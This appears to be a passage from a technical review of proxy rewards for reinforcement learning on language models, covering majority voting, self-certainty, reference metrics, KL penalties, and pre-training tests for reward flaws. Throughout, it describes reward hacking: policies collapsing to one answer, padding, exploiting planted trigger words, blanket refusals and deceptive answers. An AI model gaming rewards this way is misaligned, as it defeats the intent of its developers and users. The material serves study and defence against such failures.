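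A base model that is uncertain about many problems will probably collapse if it trains on a large set for long enough, and tuning won't prevent that. But training on a small set or starting with a better-prepared model can prevent collapse for at least several hundred steps, so these results don't show that collapse is inevitable.

### Small problem sets and early stopping

The small size of AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, helps explain why *TTRL* worked so well. He et al. confirmed the effect of dataset size by training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then levelled off without collapsing.

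They also trained on 32 problems whose initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The policy can't have learned correct solutions from those labels. It may have learned to follow the format more reliably, or to give the answers to which it already assigned high probability, as in the single-problem confidence experiments. A higher test score after vote training is therefore weak evidence that the votes were right.

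He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the policy only locally. The KL divergence reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which fits their explanation, though the difference is small. Whatever the reason, with a small set the method can make only modest improvements on a specific task and can't replace a reward over thousands of varied prompts.

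Larger sets require early stopping. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the most accurate version of the policy. This preserves the early gain but doesn't extend it.

Preparing the model before vote training can help more. Rahman and colleagues found lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, and none for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After they fine-tuned the Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, vote training improved it. Additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains much larger. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work, so the model needed examples of reasoning, not just familiarity with the subject.

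### Rephrased questions and rare answers

Another approach, Co-Rewarding, makes accidental agreement less likely by asking the policy to solve both the original problem and a rephrased version. In the formula He and colleagues give, a solution earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original problem and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. If the policy usually answers 12 to one version and 15 to the other, neither answer earns both points. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the method also uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher, which should keep the labels from following every change in the policy.

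Rephrasing can expose mistakes that depend on wording, but not a misconception that affects both versions. For example, a policy that answers 0 to everything would earn both points. According to the survey, safeguards of this kind reduce the tendency to confirm earlier mistakes but still take the reward from the model's own answers.

A bonus for rare answers directly counteracts collapse. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large the bonus must be. If training adds it to the reward before GRPO's rescaling, its coefficient must exceed 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of solutions per problem. For G = 16, that threshold is 0.37. The formula makes sense if the bonus is proportional to minus the logarithm of an answer's share of the group. When 15 solutions agree and one differs, the differing solution's bonus exceeds each of the others' by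 log 15, or 2.71, times the coefficient. At 0.37, this difference just offsets the reward of 1 that the solution lost by disagreeing. A bonus added after the rescaling needs a coefficient two to three times as large.

In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse. The policy solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts than it did with ordinary voting, but was less accurate on a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang also proved that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority. The bonus is therefore useful mainly to a team with another way to pick the right answer from the samples.

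Ding tried a related bonus that rewards variety across problems instead of within each one. In the simulations, it prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it kept the answers balanced between plus and minus, but they followed an arbitrary pattern. Accuracy still fell to chance, because variety is no better than agreement as a measure of correctness.

### Buying a few true labels

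Correcting a wrong majority answer requires information from outside the policy. For some problems a program can check the answers, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such checks to overrule popular wrong answers. Otherwise someone has to provide the correct answers, and Wang and colleagues asked which problems are worth labeling.

They measure a label's value by how much it would change the advantages, taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In the earlier example with eight solutions, the vote chose 12 and the true answer was 15, which gives a value of 5.3. If none of the eight solutions had been correct, the true label would have given every solution a reward and an advantage of 0, and the value would have been 2.8. A label is therefore most valuable when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but usually prefers a wrong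 one.

Calculating this value requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers to predict it. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable. The second estimates the value of a label for the remaining problems. CARE buys labels for the most valuable ones and drops the others from training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 base models:

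| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full supervision. Labelling a random 20% of the problems barely changed the results and sometimes made them worse, because the wrong votes on the other problems remained in the training data. Training on only the labelled problems worked better than mixing labels and votes. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from dropping doubtful votes, not just from choosing good problems to label.

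A budget of 20% still requires about 3,500 true answers for each pass through the DAPO problems, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 40% to match full supervision.

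## What separates the proxies that held up from those that failed

Each of the seven proxies has worked in some experiments and failed or fallen short in others:

| Proxy | Source of information | Best result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A reference answer | 89% of the improvement from a reward model, on Qwen2.5-7B | Fragments or padding that collect matching words |
| Embedding similarity | A reference answer and an embedding model | 3.8 points better than a trained preference model's labels, on Mistral-7B | High scores for near-copies with a wrong fact |
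| Likelihood of a known answer | A reference answer and the policy | Slightly better than a trained verifier, on short answers | Reasoning that disappears or becomes garbled |
| Image-text similarity | A pretrained image-text model | Five of eight robot poses learned perfectly, with no reward model for comparison | States that only look right |
| Toxicity classifiers and prompted judges | Another model's training data and labels | Direct ratings beat a reward model in 60% of human comparisons | Blanket refusals, lost topics and dialects, deceptive answers |
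| Confidence | The policy | Within 2 to 4 points of training with correct answers, in mathematics | Very short or repetitive text |
| Agreement among answers | The policy | The same peak accuracy as training with correct answers, on MATH | The same answer to every question |

The table doesn't rank the proxies, because its results come from different policies, prompts and measures of success. Results also vary widely within a row. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang, collects published results on how much of the gain from training with correct answers a policy can get without them. Training on self-certainty achieved 76% to 111% of that gain in six comparisons. Majority voting achieved 55% to 100% in another six, excluding two in which the policy trained on the test questions.

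Four properties might explain which proxies worked: whether a proxy's errors are in the same direction, how extreme its scores get, how far apart it scores answers to the same prompt, and how well it suits the type of prompt. Accuracy on fixed pairs of answers doesn't explain which ones worked.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Majority voting is the most puzzling success because its labels are often wrong. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was right on only 34% of the mathematics problems in Wilson and colleagues' first batch. Training on majority answers still improved the model.

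A single wrong label does little harm because GRPO calculates a change to the network's weights from each prompt and applies the sum. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. The researchers estimate that the combined update from votes raised the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 prompts whose majority answer was wrong. Problems outside the training set also improved. Of 66 hard test problems that started with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one after 20 training steps, about three times the rate expected from sampling again.

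To see when errors do matter, Wilson and colleagues split the update into two parts:

update from votes = (1 − β) × update from correct answers + E

The shrinkage, β, is the share of the correct update that is missing. E is the misdirection, the part at right angles to the correct update. Shrinkage mostly slows learning, as a lower learning rate would, but misdirection changes what the policy learns. If R is the length of E divided by the length of the correct update, then

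R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g]

B is the number of prompts, and ε is the share of them with wrong labels. The typical size of one prompt's error is s_e, and the typical size of its correct contribution is s_g. The average alignment between correct contributions from different prompts is ρ_g, and the average alignment between errors is ρ_e, or error coherence. Alignment is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

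Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and correct contributions are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02:

| Prompts | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors align as strongly as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Correct contributions share a direction, so with enough prompts their total grows almost in proportion to their number. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. If the errors also share a direction, their total grows as fast as that of the correct contributions, and adding prompts can't remove them.

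### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Wilson and colleagues tested this on 636 prompts, with 16 answers to each from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They calculated the update that each of several rewards would produce from the same answers. The table's last column gives the cosine between each reward's expected update and the correct one, after a correction for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and the correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.

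| Reward | Wrong rewards | Alignment of errors | Agreement with correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.0428 | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | 0.0420 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Ready-made reward model | – | 0.0543 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.0485 | 0.902 |
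| Answer length | – | 0.0142 | −0.415 |

Length-based flips marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, which favoured brevity on every prompt. This ruined the direction, whereas random flips left it intact even with the same number of wrong rewards.

Majority voting came slightly closer to the correct direction than the reward model did, but a general reward model isn't designed to check mathematics. Voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of these answers, so its result doesn't prove that frequent errors are harmless. The random flips are better evidence for that claim.

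The alignment of a reward's errors doesn't by itself predict how badly the reward will fail, because the size of the errors and the amount of correct signal in the reward also matter. The reward model had the most aligned errors in the table, but its update pointed in nearly the right direction, while the length reward's update pointed away from the correct direction even though its errors were less aligned.

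The comparison also leaves out prompts on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong. Correct rewards provide no training signal on those prompts, but votes can still change the policy. Adding them back for Qwen3-4B-Base lowered the agreement score only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.985, but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 because the vote update became larger.

The study covered only some of the proxies, but the others' errors can be sorted in roughly the same way. Toxicity classifiers that wrongly flag text about minority groups make the same mistake on many prompts. Confidence rewards favour predictable text on every prompt. BLEU's mistakes depend mostly on how each reference is worded, so many of them should cancel out.

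In Chang and colleagues' study, BLEU failed when Gemini's overlong responses served as references. This fits too, because those references would give the metric a similar length bias on most prompts.

Errors also cancel only if the prompts vary. A robot that trains on a single description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", has no other tasks to outweigh a mistake in its reward. This may be one reason why robots trained with image-text similarity tended to either succeed completely or fail completely on a given pose.

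The evidence from training runs is weaker than the evidence on single updates. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward and at most 26 steps. After 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7%. Training with correct answers raised this to 84.5%. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close the gap, so the gap must have a cause other than misdirection within single steps.

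One possible explanation for the failures is a slow build-up of errors. The errors from different steps had an average alignment of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the correct updates, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This is compatible with the collapses in the previous chapter, most of which took hundreds of steps. By the time a policy answers 0 to every question, it is making the same error everywhere, so the errors have clearly stopped cancelling.

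### Rare answers with extreme scores

A proxy can be right about nearly every answer and still give a few worthless ones enormous scores. The usual defence is a KL penalty, and whether it works depends on how quickly high scores become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normally distributed error.

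Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer with a score of 1,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the answer instead has a score of 10,000 and a chance of one in 100 million, raising that chance to one in 10,000 adds the same amount at a KL divergence of only 0.0008. The policy writes its usual answers the rest of the time, so the average true quality of its answers hardly changes.

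Light tails rule out this trade-off. If the chance of a score of x were e^(−x), the penalty for the same gain would be about 1 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. But if true quality and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty is weakened. The researchers doubt that the errors in real reward models are independent of quality, and they note that training won't necessarily find the harmful policies that the first result describes.

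One study tested two public reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. For one of the reward models, it was harder to tell whether scores for random strings of tokens had heavy tails. A search for strings with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. If the policy produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

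Many of the proxies, including BLEU, cosine similarity, a classifier's probability and a majority vote, are bounded, so their rewards can't have heavy tails. GRPO also limits an answer's advantage to √(G − 1) in a group of G answers, or 3.87 for 16 answers, however extreme the score. Heavy tails therefore explain few of the failures in the table. A bounded reward can still give its maximum to a useless answer, as majority voting did when policies collapsed.

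### When staying close to the starting policy helps

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. It assumes that the proxy's scores correlate positively with the true reward under the starting policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the main road moved faster, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

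Measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, the gains satisfy

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the answers the policy now writes, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true gain is at least −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

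Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare answers much more heavily than KL divergence because it uses the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm. In the example with scores of 1,000 and 10,000, chi-squared divergence stays at about 1 in both cases, while KL divergence falls towards zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. Without a penalty, the gold reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, it rose to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, so using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used.

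For robots and models that act over many steps, it matters whether the penalty applies to changes in the policy's actions or in the situations it reaches. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that writes a single answer. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Its individual actions stayed close to the starting policy's, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in actions didn't improve on the starting policy, but penalising changes in the situations reached removed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward.

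A KL penalty is therefore most useful when the proxy is reliable on the starting policy's usual answers, with errors that are neither common nor extreme. It can't do much about an error that already affects ordinary answers, because the policy can exploit that error without moving far from where it started. For example, the legal-reasoning policy in the first chapter got much worse at a KL divergence below 0.01.

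### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a scorer places the policy's answers to the same prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

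1 / variance^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Since variance doesn't depend on accuracy, a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow to train with.

The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a strong public reward model as the gold reward. The researchers trained five weaker reward models, which ranked pairs of the policy's answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. They also compressed the differences between the gold reward's scores while keeping its rankings. This compressed version had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five weaker models.

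The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than the uncompressed gold reward, whose variance was 0.256. This advantage did not last with longer training, as gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and the gold reward sometimes fell.

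After one pass, variance correlated with the gain in gold reward at 0.83, and accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. These figures come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers had deliberately compressed, so the exact values mean little.

Variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. The model that scored lowest on RewardBench, a standard test of pairwise agreement, gave every policy's answers the widest spread of scores. Those scores rose fastest in training, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with them.

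The main experiments used a method that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would undo the effect of a proxy that shrank all the reward differences within a group by the same factor. But dividing can't recover differences that a proxy doesn't record, or separate real differences from noise.

This helps explain why rounding a safety judge's probabilities to 0 or 1 gave GRPO little training signal, and why ratings from 0 to 10 led to better policies than true-or-false verdicts, even though the verdicts were more accurate. It also fits Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, in which plain probability failed on long proofs.

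Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so their spread doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for best-of-n. A proxy that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores can therefore be useful for choosing answers and poor for reinforcement learning.

### Matching the reward to the prompt

People often want a detailed answer to an open question and a short one to a factual question, so a reward that suits one can be harmful for the other. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward from simple features and tested how much this distinction matters. For open-ended prompts, the reward was

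(number of words / 100) × share of distinct three-word sequences × relevance to the prompt

The middle factor discourages padding. A 200-word answer without repetition and a 400-word answer in which only half the sequences are distinct both score 2.0 before the relevance factor is applied. For closed-ended prompts, the researchers dropped the length factor and replaced relevance to the prompt with similarity to a reference answer. They measured both kinds of relevance with a public embedding model and used GPT-4 to classify prompts as open-ended or closed-ended. In a sample of 100, they agreed with about 83% of GPT-4's classifications.

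They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version of the reward and checked whether its scores from StarlingRM, a 34-billion-parameter reward model used as the gold reward, rose during training. The table shows the results on one of the two datasets. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores during training, and the last is word overlap with reference answers on a large collection of other language tasks.

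| Reward | Correlation with gold reward | Pairwise agreement, RewardBench | Wins, AlpacaEval | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.58 | 52.2% | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length, without repetition | 0.63 | 51.2% | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length, without repetition, relevant | 0.86 | 45.4% | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full reward, by prompt type | 0.97 | 59.5% | 37.2% | 34.9 |
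| UltraRM, 13B | – | 70.6% | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM, 34B | – | 85.1% | 44.0% | 17.3 |

When length was the only proxy reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, so a short run would have made length look like a good proxy. Adding relevance kept the gold reward rising. Using a different formula for each of the two prompt types lowered the AlpacaEval win rate slightly but preserved the policy's performance on other tasks. Assigning the types at random lowered that performance from 34.9 to 28.4, so the benefit came from matching the formula to the prompt, not just from using two formulas.

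The full reward also beat UltraRM, a trained reward model, on both measures of the resulting policy, although its pairwise agreement was 11 points lower. The version without prompt types scored below chance on RewardBench but led to more AlpacaEval wins than UltraRM. On the other dataset, UltraRM scored higher on AlpacaEval, 28.0% to 23.4%, while the full reward did better on two smaller benchmarks.

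These results probably overstate how well the simple reward works. Kim and Seo chose the features by checking which ones raised StarlingRM's scores, so the design benefited from a trained reward model even though the final formula doesn't use one. GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, judged the AlpacaEval answers. In longer runs with stronger starting models, the gains levelled off after about 5,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter policy and about 2,000 for a 13-billion-parameter one. Kim and Seo claim success only for general helpfulness, not for safety or reasoning.

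The same principle applies to the other proxies. For example, BLEU suits writing better than mathematics, and likelihood suits short answers. The effect of prompt type is clearest for length, which initially helped on general requests but pointed away from the correct update on mathematics.

### Independence from the policy

Accuracy does little to explain which proxies held up. A formula with 45% agreement trained a better chatbot than some reward models did, and majority votes that were mostly wrong improved a policy at mathematics. He and colleagues argue that the source of the reward matters more in the long run. A reward from the policy itself can only strengthen preferences the policy already has, whereas a compiler or proof checker is as reliable on a strong model's output as on a weak one's. In their test of rewards from automatic checking, the policy kept improving without collapsing,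 though they call this evidence preliminary.

A reward isn't good just because it is independent of the policy. Policies have exploited answer length, which doesn't depend on the policy's beliefs, as well as toxicity classifiers, image scorers and trained reward models, which were all separate from the policy. Still, the most complete collapses came from policy-based rewards, including two self-certainty runs by Lu and colleagues in which accuracy fell to zero.

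Freezing a policy-based scorer can even make it worse. Wilson and colleagues took answers from step 20 of their majority-vote run and relabelled them using the starting model's majority answers. These old labels were nearly as accurate as the current ones (33% correct versus 35%), but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98%. *NOVER*'s early failures also occurred with a frozen scorer, and letting the scorer follow the policy was part of the fix. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits Intuitor's use of the current policy with preventing reward hacking, but the collapses in Lu and colleagues' runs show that this protection is unreliable.

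A better explanation is that the proxies that held up used outside information about each prompt. A reference answer or a set of program tests changes from one prompt to the next, so its errors are less likely to repeat across prompts, and the policy can't alter it. A frozen classifier is also independent of the policy, but it repeats its mistakes across prompts. A reward computed from the policy itself can develop shared errors as the policy changes. This would explain why BLEU, a crude measure, worked with good references, while training against a far more sophisticated classifier led a policy to refuse almost everything. But Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU for only one pass over 5,000 prompts, so this explanation hasn't been tested in runs as long as those in which voting and confidence rewards collapsed.

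## How to find a proxy's failures before training on it

A long training run is an expensive way to discover that a proxy is flawed. Cheaper tests can find many flaws beforehand. None of them reliably predicts how training will turn out, so even a proxy that passes them all needs watching during the run. From cheapest to most expensive, the main tests are:

| Test | What it takes | What it can reveal |
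|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | A few hundred judged answer pairs | Types of prompt on which the proxy is no better than a simple rule |
| Edited pairs | A few hundred reference answers | High scores for false or padded answers |
| Ranking known policies | Answers from models of known quality | A proxy that prefers worse models |
| Repeated ratings | About 300 answers, each rated twice | How much light optimisation should help |
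| Best-of-n curve | Many answers per prompt and a trusted judge | The n at which quality starts to fall |
| Update directions | Correct answers and a gradient for each sampled answer | Errors that point the same way on many prompts |
| Trial runs with a random reward | Several short training runs | Gains that have nothing to do with the proxy |

### Agreement by type of prompt

A proxy can have high overall agreement and still be useless on one type of prompt, so a team should calculate agreement separately for each type and compare it with that of a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer. With 200 pairs of one type, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful proxy from random guessing but too large to rank two good ones. The answers should come from the policy the team plans to train, because a scorer can be much less accurate on another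 model's answers.

High agreement is weak evidence that training will work. Agreement correlated with the trained policy's quality at only 0.34 in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments, and at −0.28 across the six rewards Razin and colleagues compared. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that accuracy before training predicts only the rough direction of the result. In one of those studies, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing an answer checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

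For a proxy that simply passes or fails each answer, two error rates are more informative than accuracy. Subtracting both from 1 gives a measure of how much signal is left:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of correct answers failed)

J is the share of correct answers a proxy passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If the proxy's errors are random, the policy should improve when J is positive and get worse when J is negative. A proxy that passes 25% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones has a J of 0.60, and so does one that passes no wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones. The second proxy is usually safer. In a code-generation experiment with J fixed at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were rejected correct answers and 14.6% when most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8% without errors.

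### Edited answer pairs

Edited pairs test for one flaw at a time. The team takes a good answer, changes one thing, and checks whether the score moves as it should:

| Edit | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Change a number, name or date | Fall sharply |
| Add or remove "not" | Fall sharply |
| Repeat the same content in more words | Not rise |
| Reword without changing the meaning | Barely change |
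| Add a stock opening such as "Certainly!" | Not rise |

The hardest and most useful test is whether the proxy scores a correct rewording above a false near-copy, because the policy will face that choice during training. Embedding models often fail this test, as described in the chapter on embedding similarity.

For prompted judges, the edits should include answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers submitted single symbols or openings such as "Thought Process:" as complete answers. Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of them on average, and GPT-4o approved 14.6%. Rewording answers can also reveal that a policy has learned a style instead of a skill. When researchers rephrased the answers of a policy trained on a scorer of reasoning steps, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

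A flaw matters more if the policy can easily find it. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a policy on simple reasoning tasks using a checker that wrongly passed certain answers. When the checker passed any answer containing the trigger word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. The loss depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's expected reward, multiplied by how often the policy already used the trigger.

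A team can estimate the same product for each flaw it finds. A phrase that raises the reward by 0.5 and appears in one answer in 50 gives 0.01. One that raises it by 0.9 but appears in only one answer in 10,000 gives 0.00009, so the first needs fixing more urgently. But a low product doesn't guarantee safety in a long training run. In a study that planted eight biases in a judge, policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

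### Ranking policies of known quality

Edited answers are artificial, so another approach checks whether the proxy gives higher scores to better policies. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, do this without training any policy on the reward. They start with pairs of attempts at a task, one good and one bad, and train a first policy to imitate the bad attempts. From the good attempts, they estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice. They then adjust the policy repeatedly:

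new probability ∝ old probability × e^(advantage/α)

In theory, every adjustment improves the policy until it matches the good attempts. This produces a series of policies in known order, from worst to best. The candidate reward then scores each policy's attempts, and the test result is the rank correlation between the order of those scores and the known order. A reward that swaps the top two of five policies gets 0.9.

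The method outperformed earlier measures of reward quality, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on grid navigation and continuous control. It also assumes that all the good attempts come from an ideal expert. A language-model team could adapt the idea by using the proxy to score answers from five models that people have already ranked. A proxy that ranks the models wrongly is a poor choice, but a correct ranking is weaker evidence because none of those models learned to exploit the proxy.

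### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Best-of-n and training favour high-scoring answers, so a proxy's usefulness depends on how good those answers are. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate this from a few hundred answers that people have rated at least twice. For a small KL divergence d, they forecast that human ratings will rise by

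A × √d + B × d

Let Z be an answer's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, and J its human rating minus the average rating. Then

A = √2 × mean(J × Z)

B = mean(J × Z²) − ⅔ × mean(J × Z) × mean(Z³)

A measures how closely the proxy follows the ratings. B is usually negative when answers with extreme proxy scores are worse than a straight line would predict, and a negative B makes the gain level off. If A is 0.71 and B is −0.30, the forecast gain at d = 0.10 is 0.22 − 0.03, or about 0.19.

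The researchers tested the forecast on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They calculated A and B from 30% of the answers, then measured how much the average rating of the remaining answers rose when they gave high-scoring ones more weight. On summaries, the true gain at d = 0.10 averaged 0.215, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average. Using A alone nearly doubled the error, to 0.031. Rating 300 answers a second time takes little extra work.

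Choi and colleagues checked the forecast only for very light optimisation, up to a divergence of 0.10, whereas even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19. The forecast was also much less accurate for real training. When a model was trained directly on preference pairs in a small test, it achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have produced. The forecast's average error was 0.017, against a true gain of only 0.021.

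### Best-of-n curves

A best-of-n curve tests stronger optimisation without training. The team samples many answers to each prompt, ranks them by proxy score, and has a trusted judge score them too. It doesn't need new samples for each n. If an answer ranks kth from the bottom among N, the chance that it wins a draw of n answers (with repeats allowed) is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

Weighting the judge's scores by these chances gives the expected quality for any n. Suppose four answers, from lowest to highest proxy score, have true scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. Expected quality is 0.43 for n = 1 and rises to 0.53 for n = 3. It falls to 0.45 for n = 8 because the top-ranked answer, whose true score is only 0.4, is chosen more often as n grows.

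With 64 answers and n = 16, the winner comes from the top eight 88% of the time, so the judge can also skip most of the low-ranked answers. HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues use to estimate the best n, needs only one calibration and works with models that can only be queried.

If quality falls at a modest n, the proxy has a flaw that training will probably exploit too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection, training and automatic prompt-writing can all exploit the same scoring error. For example, if a scorer rewards length, selection will favour long answers and training will make the policy more verbose. The methods differ in how quickly they produce the behaviour.

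A curve that keeps rising is less reassuring, because a rare flaw of the kind described in the first chapter may not show in it. If one answer in 10,000 has a worthless feature that earns the top score, such an answer wins on only 2.5% of prompts with n = 256, too few to bend the curve visibly. But across 200 prompts the team would have sampled 51,200 answers, about five of them with the feature. Reading the highest-scoring answers can therefore reveal a flaw that doesn't show in the average.

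### Comparing update directions

Some proxies look accurate on individual answers but push the policy in the wrong direction over a whole batch. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes how to test for this without a training run. The researchers store a compressed gradient for each sampled answer. This gradient is the change in the model's weights that would make the answer more likely. The update from any reward is a weighted sum of these gradients, so the researchers can compare a dozen candidate rewards on one set of answers.

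The cosine between the proxy's update and the correct one needs a benchmark, because even correct updates differ from one set of prompts to another. The researchers split the prompts into two halves and calculate

corrected agreement = X / √(Y × Z)

X is the cosine between the proxy's update on one half and the correct update on the other. Y is the cosine between the correct updates on the two halves, and Z is the cosine between the proxy's updates on them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X was 0.40 for majority voting, but Y was only slightly higher, at 0.44. The corrected figure is not reported when Z is below 0.3, because it becomes unstable.

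The test used 151 to 636 prompts per model, with 16 answers to each. A proxy can pass and still train a worse policy than correct answers do, as majority voting did. The result also depends on the policy. A version of self-certainty adjusted for length scored 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models, so a team has to repeat the test for each model it wants to train. For open-ended writing, a trusted judge's scores would have to replace the correct answers, and the judge's errors would affect the result.

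### Model Collapse Step

A short training run that is meant to fail can also be informative. He et al. trained models on their own majority votes and recorded each model's Model Collapse Step, the first step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. They tested whether models that collapse later also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

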